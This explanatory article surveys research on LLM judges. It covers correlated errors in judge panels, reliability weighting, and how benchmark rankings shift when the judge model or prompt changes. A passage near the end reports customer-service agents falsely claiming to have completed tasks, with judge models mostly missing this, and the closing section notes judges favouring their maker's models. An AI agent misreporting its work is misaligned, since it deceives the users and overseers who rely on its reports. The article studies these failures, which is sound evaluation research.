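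On other tasks, models agree much less. In a fact-checking exercise in May 2026, five leading models labelled 1,000 recent claims from the public as true, mostly true, misleading or false. All five gave the same label to only 33% of the claims, and α was 0.64. On 21% of the claims, at least one model answered "true" and another "false". Some of the disagreement came from how the models used the scale. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 94% of claims either "true" or "false", compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.7. Two of the five models could search the web. Only one label per claim can be correct, so at least one model was wrong on 67% of the claims, but calculating how correlated the errors were would require human labels.

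### Nine judges and about two votes

Measuring that correlation well requires reference labels with little noise. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used ChaosNLI, a collection in which every item has labels from 100 people. Most items test natural language inference, in which the judge decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

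On 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the judges were right between 64% and 72% of the time. Their errors had an average φ of 0.391 over the 36 possible pairs of judges. Kohli converted this into an effective number of judges using a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish devised for surveys. The average of k independent measurements, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/k. If every two measurements have a correlation of φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The average is then only as precise as that of

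k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent measurements. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so no number of judges with this correlation could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

| Judges | Effective number at φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

A second judge therefore adds less than half a vote, and the last four judges together add less than a quarter of one.

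The effective number describes the precision of an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) has a formula for that. Unlike the simplest model of voting, the formula lets the probability that a vote is right vary between items. This probability follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is its average, s = 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation between votes. Some items are then easy for every judge, and nearly all judges get others wrong. The paper applies the formula to repeated votes by one model, but the formula also closely fits Kohli's mixed panel. The table below uses the judges' average accuracy of 67.5% for p and 0.391 for ρ.

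| | Independent votes | Correlated votes | Kohli's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine judges right | 3% | 29% | 29% |
| All nine judges wrong | 0.004% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Majority right | 87% | 71% | 72% |

Kohli's own simulation gives a higher figure for independent judges, about 94%. With three labels, four correct votes can win if the five wrong ones are split, whereas the table's calculated figures require at least five correct votes. By either calculation, most of the benefit expected from nine votes didn't appear.

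Unanimous judges were also wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label matched the human one 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would be right on about 99.98% of such items. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge disagreed. Disagreement within a panel is therefore a reasonable way to pick items for people to check.

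Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94 and also made the panel less accurate.

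A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found shared errors between models from different developers, but substantially more between models with the same developer or base architecture. It measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is a useful alternative to φ when questions have several wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors. The study notes that this doesn't necessarily mean they have the same blind spots, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and better models choose those more often. Even so, the judges most worth including in a panel are also the most likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

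### Are the shared errors really errors?

φ depends on the reference. If the most common human label is wrong and nine judges all give the right answer, the calculation records nine correlated errors. It also does so if the item has no single right answer and the judges happen to share the minority reading.

The unusual ambiguity of MNLI items in ChaosNLI explains some of the result. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 items. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label was chosen by half the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's supposedly wrong answer.

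But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation between judges' errors. On the 179 clear items, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060. The errors also leaned toward one label. In about half of the 51 cases, the panel answered "contradiction" when the people's answer was "neutral" or "entailment".

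Kohli estimates that a panel of people would have an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on the three ChaosNLI datasets, about twice that of the LLM panel. I would treat this comparison with caution. The human figure comes from drawing ten labels per item from the pooled responses, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The reference label is also the majority choice of those same people, so a mistake that most of them make is counted as correct.

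*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether judges that apply written criteria make the same mistakes. Three LLM judges were checked on 84 confident errors by a judge model called Decider, and they repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. The judges may be following a criterion whose wording points clearly to one answer while the human label departs from it, in which case the fault may lie in the criterion or the label. However, all 12 of one judge model's confident errors on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, contradicted a unanimous verdict from physicians, which makes a bad label a less likely explanation for those errors.

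Kohli's evidence has other limits. Three of the four datasets involve short inference problems, and judges may share more or fewer errors on long answers and code. Several of the judges were old by late 2026. The fourth dataset, RewardBench, is closer to the kind of judging used in benchmarks. The effective number on it was 1.99, even though the panel was right 92.7% of the time.

### The case for panels

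The best-known argument for panels comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, they found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own answers, and cost less than a seventh as much. Kohli's results look like a contradiction:

| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
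|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The two findings are compatible because they compare the panel with different judges. Verga and colleagues used a large judge of the kind that benchmark makers were already using, which isn't necessarily the best judge for a given task. Kohli used the judge that did best on each dataset, which nobody can identify without human labels. Selecting that judge on the same items used to evaluate it also inflates its score slightly.

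The best judge also changed from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI, where it beat the panel by 6.5 points. On MNLI, a very similar task, its accuracy was 68.3%, 3.7 points below the panel's. The panel was also 4.5 points more accurate on MNLI than its average member. Using a panel therefore sacrifices some accuracy when the best judge is known, but protects against choosing a poor one when it isn't.

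*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in a small clinical study. The researchers wrote 16 messages in the voice of people experiencing psychosis and collected four chatbots' replies to each. Three judges then answered seven yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. The researchers compared the judges' answers with the consensus of two human raters.

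| Judge | κ with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Majority of the three judges | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |

The difference between 0.75 and 0.74 is far too small to matter with 64 replies, but choosing Kimi K2 alone would have been a clear mistake. The judges agreed with each other slightly less (κ of 0.51, 0.58 and 0.70, averaging 0.60) than with the human consensus (averaging 0.66), which may be why the vote could make up for its weakest member. The vote did not help with every question. On whether a reply embellished a delusion, the majority's κ was only 0.34. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study can't show how closely the panel would match a psychiatrist.

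A panel of judges can match its best member and still predict human preferences poorly. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, eight judges predicted whether people preferred one reply, the other or neither. Their majority vote was right 47.9% of the time in one condition and 50.4% in the other, almost exactly matching the best single judge in each. A small model, Qwen3-8B, beat the vote in both conditions after training on human preferences. The eight judges apparently lacked information about what people wanted that pooling their votes couldn't supply.

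Asking one judge several times helps even less, because a model's repeated votes tend to contain the same errors. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five on LLMBar, a set of two-way choices. This example is slightly unusual because the judge does worse than chance, so a majority of five independent votes would have been right only 43% of the time.

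### Weighting judges by reliability

Instead of choosing one judge or counting all of them equally, a benchmark can give better judges more weight. The difficulty is finding out which ones are better without human labels. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do so by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that judge k prefers system i to system j becomes

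P = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))),

where sᵢ is the logarithm of system i's strength and γₖ measures how sharply judge k distinguishes between systems. If every γ is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For two systems whose scores differ by 1, a judge with a γ of 3 prefers the stronger one 95% of the time. With a γ of 1 it does so 73% of the time, and with a γ of 0.05 it is almost guessing, at 51%.

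A computer then searches for the scores and γ values that make the observed verdicts most probable. A judge gets a high γ if its choices fit the ranking based on all the verdicts. Each verdict's effect on the scores is proportional to the judge's γ, so a judge that mostly guesses has little influence. The method assumes that every γ is positive, so it doesn't allow for judges that consistently prefer the weaker system.

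In one test, Xu, Tan and colleagues mixed six weaker judges with two they had identified beforehand as strong. The two strong judges received the highest γ values, 3.5 and 2.9, and the weakest judge received 0.05. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference ranking came from applying the same weighted method to the full data, so the comparison is biased in favour of weighting.

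A better test used human votes from Chatbot Arena. With ten judges and 20 chatbots, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 without weights and 0.996 with them. This means the sum of squared rank differences fell from 40 to 6, and three swaps of neighbouring chatbots would be enough to produce a 6. The chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, and such a wide range of ability makes high correlations easier to get. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers count as a success. But GPT-4's weighted score was 0.728 and Claude-v1's was 0.725, each with a margin of about 0.21, so the verdicts didn't clearly separate them.

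The method's main weakness is that it assumes the judges' errors are independent once the scores and γ values are fixed. Suppose seven of ten judges favour long answers and three ignore length. The seven tend to agree with each other, so the fitted ranking favours systems that write long answers. The seven then receive high weights for agreeing with that ranking and the three receive low ones, so the accurate judges have less influence than they would in an equal vote. Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that γ measures how well a judge fits the learned ranking, not whether the judge is correct, and they leave shared biases to future work.

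In the student-code study by Jain and colleagues, such a method could easily have penalized Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge that caught the most invalid comments. Its disagreement with the other judges would have made it look unreliable on the comments where it was most useful.

Shared errors also make the results look too certain. If nine judges assess every question and their errors have a φ of 0.391, the true standard error is about twice the one calculated by assuming the verdicts are independent, since √(1 + 8 × 0.391) is 2.03.

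Kohli tried Dawid–Skene, an older method based on the same idea. It estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement between judges. Compared with a majority vote, it lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires human labels, raised MNLI accuracy only to 72.2%. Weights that also accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but reduced it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

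## Whether benchmark conclusions survive a change of judge

The most direct test of whether a benchmark's result depends on its judge is to have another judge score the same answers. Results of such tests were published for several benchmarks in 2026. Some winners and rankings stayed the same and others changed, while absolute scores often changed a lot.

### What has to stay fixed

To isolate the effect of changing the judge, researchers must give every judge the same answers, prompt and rubric, and turn the verdicts into scores by the same rules. They can't have the systems being tested answer again for the second judge, because the new answers would change the scores too.

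The judges must also score the same items, because otherwise the winner can change even if they never disagree. Suppose the first judge passes system A on 80% of 80 easy tasks and 20% of 20 hard ones, and passes system B on 70% of both. B leads overall, 70% to 68%. If a second judge gives the same verdicts on the easy tasks but no readable verdicts on the hard ones, only the easy tasks count, and A leads 80% to 70%.

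Missing verdicts are a practical problem when comparing judges. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of 8,750 attempts at coding tasks. The researchers based their main comparison on the 8,743 attempts that the other three judges all scored, and reported Claude separately on a matched subset.

It also helps to state the conclusion before changing the judge, because anyone who chooses a conclusion afterwards can usually find one that held. For example, a new judge can leave the ranking broadly the same but move system A out of first place.

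### What a swap shows without human labels

If two judges pick different winners, at least one of them is wrong, but changing the judge doesn't show which. Agreement rules out an error unique to the first judge, but not a mistake they share.

Changing the judge shows only the difference between the two judges' biases, not how much bias they share. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points under one judge and by 2 under another. A could really be 1 point better, with the judges favouring it by 5 points and 1 point, or B could really be 3 points better, with the judges favouring A by 9 and 5. Both explanations fit the scores equally well. Judges' errors are often strongly correlated, so a large shared bias is a real possibility, and ruling it out requires human labels or correct answers.

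### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study from November 2026, had five judges score 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The researchers fixed their hypotheses, prompt and analysis in advance. Each comparison had a human label, which was the vote of the visitor who had asked the question.

The sample comes from a public release of 135,634 comparisons from 2025. It includes only conversations with a single question and a vote for one of the two answers, and excludes very long texts. It covers nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, and 33 of the 36 possible pairs. More than a third of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

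As in the 2023 MT-Bench study, a win had to hold in both answer orders, or it counted as a tie. The researchers then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each judge's verdicts and to the human votes, and compared the rankings. They tested four hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Criterion set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H1: judges often disagree with single votes but still rank the systems well | Median κ below 0.6 and median τ above 0.8 | Not supported: κ was 0.22 and τ was 0.67 |
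| H2: a conclusion that judges from two providers share is more often right than one judge's conclusion | Higher average precision | Supported: 0.90 against 0.80 |
| H3: a judge needs at most twice as many verdicts as human votes | Median ratio of 2 or less | Held for four of five judges |
| H4: judges disagree with the vote together more often than independent judges would | Observed rate above the expected one | Supported: 15.8% against 3.5% |

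H1 tests a common reading of earlier work such as JuStRank, that a judge's mistakes on single items have little effect on the ranking. The table below gives the relevant results. The estimated agreement excludes comparisons the judge called ties.

| Judge | κ with votes | Ties | Estimated agreement without ties | τ with human ranking | Pairs ordered differently, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 15% | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
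| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 18% | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13% | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 12% | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22% | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | – | – | 0.78 | 4 |

The low κ values look worse than they are. The human reference is one vote per comparison, and if voters chose the better answer 80% of the time, even a judge that was always right would reach a κ of only 0.6. The treatment of ties lowers κ further. The researchers excluded comparisons that people had called ties, but the judges could still call them, and each such verdict counted as a disagreement. If a judge and the voters both choose the two sides equally often,

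κ = (2a − 1)(1 − t) / (1 + t),

where t is the judge's share of ties and a is its agreement with voters on the rest. With 15% ties, κ can't exceed 0.74 even if the judge matches every vote on the other 85%. The agreement estimates in the table come from solving this formula for a. They show that ties explain only part of the disagreement, especially for Luna, which was close to guessing even when it picked a winner.

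H1 failed because of the rankings. Haiku's ranking differs from the voters' on 2 of the 36 pairs and Luna's differs from the voters' on 15, so replacing Haiku with Luna would change the order of at least 13 pairs. Replacing Haiku with Flash-Lite would change at most 4. A researcher who tried only Flash-Lite as the replacement would have concluded that the ranking was stable.

The two larger Anthropic models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. The researchers suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they can't test this with their data. A model that agrees more often with these votes has preferences closer to the voters' but isn't necessarily a better judge.

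A single judge's τ also doesn't show why its ranking is wrong. The researchers simulated judges that had the same rates of ties and agreement as the real ones but made random errors, and all five observed values of τ fell within the range of the simulated values. With nine systems, random errors can distort a ranking as much as bias can.

### When a second judge confirms the result

People significantly preferred one system in 23 of the 33 pairs. The researchers counted how often each judge reached a significant conclusion about these pairs (its coverage) and how often that conclusion matched the human one (its precision). They also paired cheaper judges from different providers and required both to reach the same conclusion.

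| Source | Conclusions reached, of 23 | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 17 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Opus 5.5 | 17 | 15 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
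| Majority of all five | 21 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Only half of Luna's significant conclusions were correct, so a significant result from one judge can be no more reliable than a coin toss. Requiring a second judge to agree removed six of Luna's seven mistakes. This accounts for the whole gain in H2, because requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other brought no improvement. Those two judges made the same single mistake, so replacing one with the other would not have revealed it.

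The researchers warn that a user can't tell these situations apart, since a conclusion that Haiku shares with Luna looks the same as one it shares with Flash-Lite. This is true of any single conclusion, but agreement across all the pairs is more informative. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, while Haiku and Luna reached a shared conclusion on only eight. Such a low figure suggests that one judge is unreliable for the task. Without human labels, though, a user can't tell which one, even by adding a third judge, because the odd one out could be the only judge that is right.

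### Pairs that never converged

Collecting more verdicts would be enough if noise were the only problem. To test whether it was, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair of systems and checked which system each sample favoured. They counted a judge as having converged at the smallest sample size at which 95% of the samples favoured the same system as the full set of human votes. The table covers the 23 pairs on which the human win rate was at least 10 percentage points from 50%.

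| Source | 25 were enough | 50 or 100 needed | Never converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 18 | 2 | 3 |

Where Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the voters, they needed fewer verdicts than the voters did, and 25 were nearly always enough. The other three judges failed on between 26% and 70% of the pairs, because the win rate from their verdicts was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. More verdicts can eventually settle a pair that is too close to 50%, but they can't correct the bias that puts a win rate on the wrong side.

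H3's criterion uses the median pair, so Opus met it even though it never converged on eight of the 23 pairs.

### How much the study's limits matter

H4 is hard to interpret mainly because each comparison has only one human vote. The three cheaper judges all picked a winner on 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of them. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened on only 3.5%. But every competent judge will disagree with an unusual vote, which could explain much of the excess. Unusual votes matter less when the researchers average many votes for a pair of systems, and at that level the three judges shared only one mistake in 23.

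Luna ran with reasoning turned off, and the researchers can't say whether this caused its poor results. It can't be the whole explanation, since Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two judges closest to the voters. Still, these results shouldn't be used to judge Luna in general, and H2 depends almost entirely on them.

The original plan included a sixth judge, an open-weight model. The researchers dropped it after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges, because they decided not to open another hosting account. Even a sixth judge with a perfect ranking would have raised the median τ only to 0.78, below the threshold for H1, so the late change doesn't affect that result, though it would normally be a serious concern. The conclusion about H2 is less certain, because another cheap judge would have increased the number of cross-provider pairs from three to six.

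All nine systems date from 2025, and the study used only one prompt, so the results give little idea of how often judges as poor as Luna occur. But they do show that a current model from a leading company can produce a nearly unrelated ranking without any sign of this in its verdicts.

### Benchmarks that tested their own conclusions

Some benchmark makers have tested their own results by swapping the judge. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one dialogue, a user who has finished planning an art installation mentions loading the car after work. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order of installation, while a poor one just says to drive safely. The packing advice is an example of "recovery", meaning useful help after the main task is complete.

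GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 came first. To check for favouritism, Harfi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 score the same answers from seven models on 50 of the 198 dialogues. They compared only the items that all three judges scored. The table gives the overall scores as percentages.

| System | Judge: GPT-5.4 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.7 | Judge: Kimi K2.6 |
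|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

GPT-5.5 lost its 7.1-point lead under both new judges and fell to third place under Kimi. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, so the new leader's position isn't secure either.

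On recovery, GPT-5.5 stayed first under all three judges, but its lead over the next model fell from 25.5 points to 8.2 under Claude and 5.0 under Kimi. With only about 50 recovery items per model, a score near 35% has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so the lead under either new judge could be due to which dialogues were sampled.

For the overall scores, the rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ranking and Kimi's was 0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.96, so Harfi and colleagues are too generous in saying that the swap preserved the rankings. All three judges also used the rubrics that GPT-5.4 had written. This was the right way to isolate the effect of changing the judge, but if those rubrics happen to describe the kind of help that OpenAI's models give, all three judges would have rewarded it.

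A ranking can also look stable because only part of it depends on the judge. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize a person from a face, a voice or a description, and then answer a question about them. An LLM judge marks the responses to 391 of the 750 questions, where the supplied material contains the answer. In the other 359 the person is absent, so the model should decline to answer, and a program checks for phrases such as "cannot determine".

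Oh and colleagues replaced the original judge, GPT-5.4 mini, with GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier set of 11 models. The two judges agreed on 81% to 92% of items, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave most models lower scores.

| New judge | Rank correlation, all 750 questions | Rank correlation, 391 judged questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The top model stayed the same under both judges. Oh and colleagues conclude that the main ranking, which uses all the questions, is reasonably robust. That is true of the benchmark, but much of the stability comes from questions that no judge marks. In the paper's main results, the models correctly declined between about 5% and 40% of the time. This difference alone accounts for up to 17 points of the combined score, and changing the judge can't affect it. The lower correlations better indicate how much the judges agree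 on the order of the models.

*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has the most stable results. In this benchmark, AI agents continue real research projects from the point a researcher had reached, and a judge checks each result against a list of about 16 yes-or-no requirements. As judges given identical inputs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts (κ = 0.72).

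| | Qwen passed | Qwen failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek passed | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek failed | 648 | 1,116 |

In over 90% of the disagreements, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it. Qwen passed 88% of all items and DeepSeek passed 82%, but Qwen passed more than a third of the items that DeepSeek failed. The two judges would therefore give quite different answers about which requirements an agent had missed.

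The difference in strictness hardly affected the ranking. On a subset of 20 tasks, the rank correlation between the two judges' average item scores was 0.96, which with seven systems means that only one pair of adjacent systems swapped places. GPT-6.1 Sol came first under both judges. It had also come first under the benchmark's usual judge, GLM-5.3, although those older scores didn't use matched inputs. Rankings by the share of tasks on which a system passed every item were slightly less stable, with an average correlation of 0.90 across the three pairs of judges, compared with 0.95 for item scores.

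ARE-bench's checklist items are specific, and requiring judges to cite evidence may leave them less room for taste than asking them which answer is better. But Lin and colleagues had no human labels for this comparison, so they can't tell whether DeepSeek was too strict or Qwen too lenient, or whether both missed the same faults.

### Changing only the judge's prompt

A test that swaps judge models has to keep the prompt fixed, because prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured the effect of prompt wording using HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful content. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses using 12 prompts. Each prompt told it to assess a response either claim by claim or as a whole, and either gave it an expert persona or didn't. Zhang wrote three versions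 of each of these four combinations, all with the same definition of harm.

The table shows the lowest and highest shares of responses that the judge labeled harmful, and the largest difference between versions of the same type.

| System | Lowest | Highest | Largest difference from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
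| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Most of the variation came from changes that look trivial. For example, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 13.3% under a claim-by-claim prompt that calls the judge an expert in AI safety assessment, and 33.3% under another that calls it a seasoned content safety specialist.

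Copyright requests explain most of this instability. The harmful rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4, and chemical and biological requests varied by only 4.3. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the overall rate changed, averaged over the six models. The shared definition of harm refers to "specific, actionable information", which suits instructions for a weapon much better than a paraphrased song. The judge may therefore have decided differently under each prompt what counts as harm in a copyright request.

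The rankings changed much less than the rates. The average τ between two prompts was 0.89, so less than one of the 15 model pairs changed order on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least stable. When Zhang resampled the requests, at least two prompts ranked them differently in 83.6% of the samples. This figure overstates the instability, because one prompt that differs from the other 11 is enough for a sample to count. In the original data, Claude had the lower rate under nine prompts and GLM-5 under two, with one tie.

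Zhang also ran an experiment with three judges but gave them different prompts, so the results can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording. GLM-5 judged all the third versions and reported harm in 14.2% of responses on average, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2 on other prompts. Zhang describes GLM-5's rates as systematically higher. Claude judged every prompt in the main experiment, however, which allows a fairer comparison. The last column averages Claude's published rates over the same prompts and the six models.

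| Prompts | Judge in the second experiment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Third version of all four types | GLM-5: 14.2% | 17.0% |
| First two versions, whole response | MiniMax M2: 8.6% | 11.6% |

When both judges used the same prompts, GLM-5 gave lower harm rates than Claude. GLM-5 had looked stricter only because all of the third versions of the prompts were run with it, and those versions produced high rates under either judge. The judges differed by about 3 points in each comparison, much less than rewording the prompt alone could change the rate for most of the systems. Zhang had no human labels, so neither experiment shows which prompt or judge was most accurate.

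### Failures that a stronger judge still misses

Switching to a better judge doesn't always help if the transcript can lead both judges to make the same mistake. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied 2,160 episodes from tau2-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service for airlines and shops. The agents can change records in a database, and the benchmark normally scores an episode by comparing the final records with the correct ones.

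Im also had an LLM judge decide whether each episode had succeeded. The judge gave the same verdict when repeated 98.2% of the time, but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Im compared it with a simple rule that uses no language model and only checks whether the agent changed the database when, and only when, it should have. In one group of 11 failures, the judge passed 10 or 11, depending on whether it saw the policy or the transcript, and a stronger judge passed six. The rule caught all 11. On episodes labelled by two human annotators, no judge did significantly better than the rule.

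Eleven cases are too few to estimate how often judges miss such failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) provides broader evidence from the same benchmark by testing whether judges can recognize false successes, where an agent reports that it has finished a task but hasn't. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a random false success a higher failure score than a random real success, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. None of the five judge models exceeded 0.65 under any of the prompts tested, even when given the full correct specification of the task. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

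The judges appear to have relied on the agents' language. They gave much lower failure scores to agents that confidently claimed success than to agents that admitted failure, whatever had happened. Replacing one of these five judges with another might well have left a benchmark's conclusions unchanged, because all five responded to the same misleading cue. When a program can check the outcome, comparing a judge's scores with the program's result is a better test than comparing them with a second judge's opinion.

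### Which conclusions are most fragile

The table sorts the results by type of conclusion, with the most fragile first. It includes Zhang's prompt changes because a benchmark that adopts a new judge often adopts a new prompt too.

| Conclusion | Where it held | Where it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score or pass rate | GPT-4.1's harmful rate stayed between 3% and 5% | DeepSeek V3's ranged from 13% to 38% |
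| Size of a lead | – | GPT-5.5's recovery lead fell from 25.5 to 5.0 points |
| Order of similar systems | ARE-bench: one pair of neighbours changed places | GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HarmBench |
| Significant difference between two systems | Haiku and Flash-Lite: 22 of 23 correct | GPT-6 Luna: 7 of 14 correct |
| Winner, or worst system | ARE-bench, Omni-Persona, recovery in ProactBench, DeepSeek V3 on HarmBench | Overall winner in ProactBench |

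Absolute scores change most easily when the judge changes, because judges differ in strictness even when they agree about which answers are better. This makes pass marks especially risky. If a safety policy required a harmful rate below 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under three of Zhang's prompts and failed under nine, although it ranked as the least safe of the six models under every prompt.

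A stricter judge lowers scores, but the ranking changes only if the judges differ in how they treat particular systems. Rankings are therefore more likely than scores to survive a change of judge, provided that both judges are reasonably good at the task. In the Arena study, Luna did not meet that condition, and its verdicts overturned much of the ranking, including differences that the human votes had clearly established.

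Findings about which system won survived a change of judge more often than other findings, but the size of the original lead is a poor guide to whether they will survive. In ProactBench, a 7-point overall lead vanished under a different judge, and a 25-point lead on recovery shrank enough that sampling error could explain it. A large lead may come from the judge itself, particularly when the same company made the judge and the leading system.

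## Judges that favour their own answers or their maker's models

When three judges scored the same ProactBench answers, each gave its own maker's model a higher score than the other two judges did. The judges' average scores were all between 57 and 59, so differences in overall leniency don't explain the pattern.

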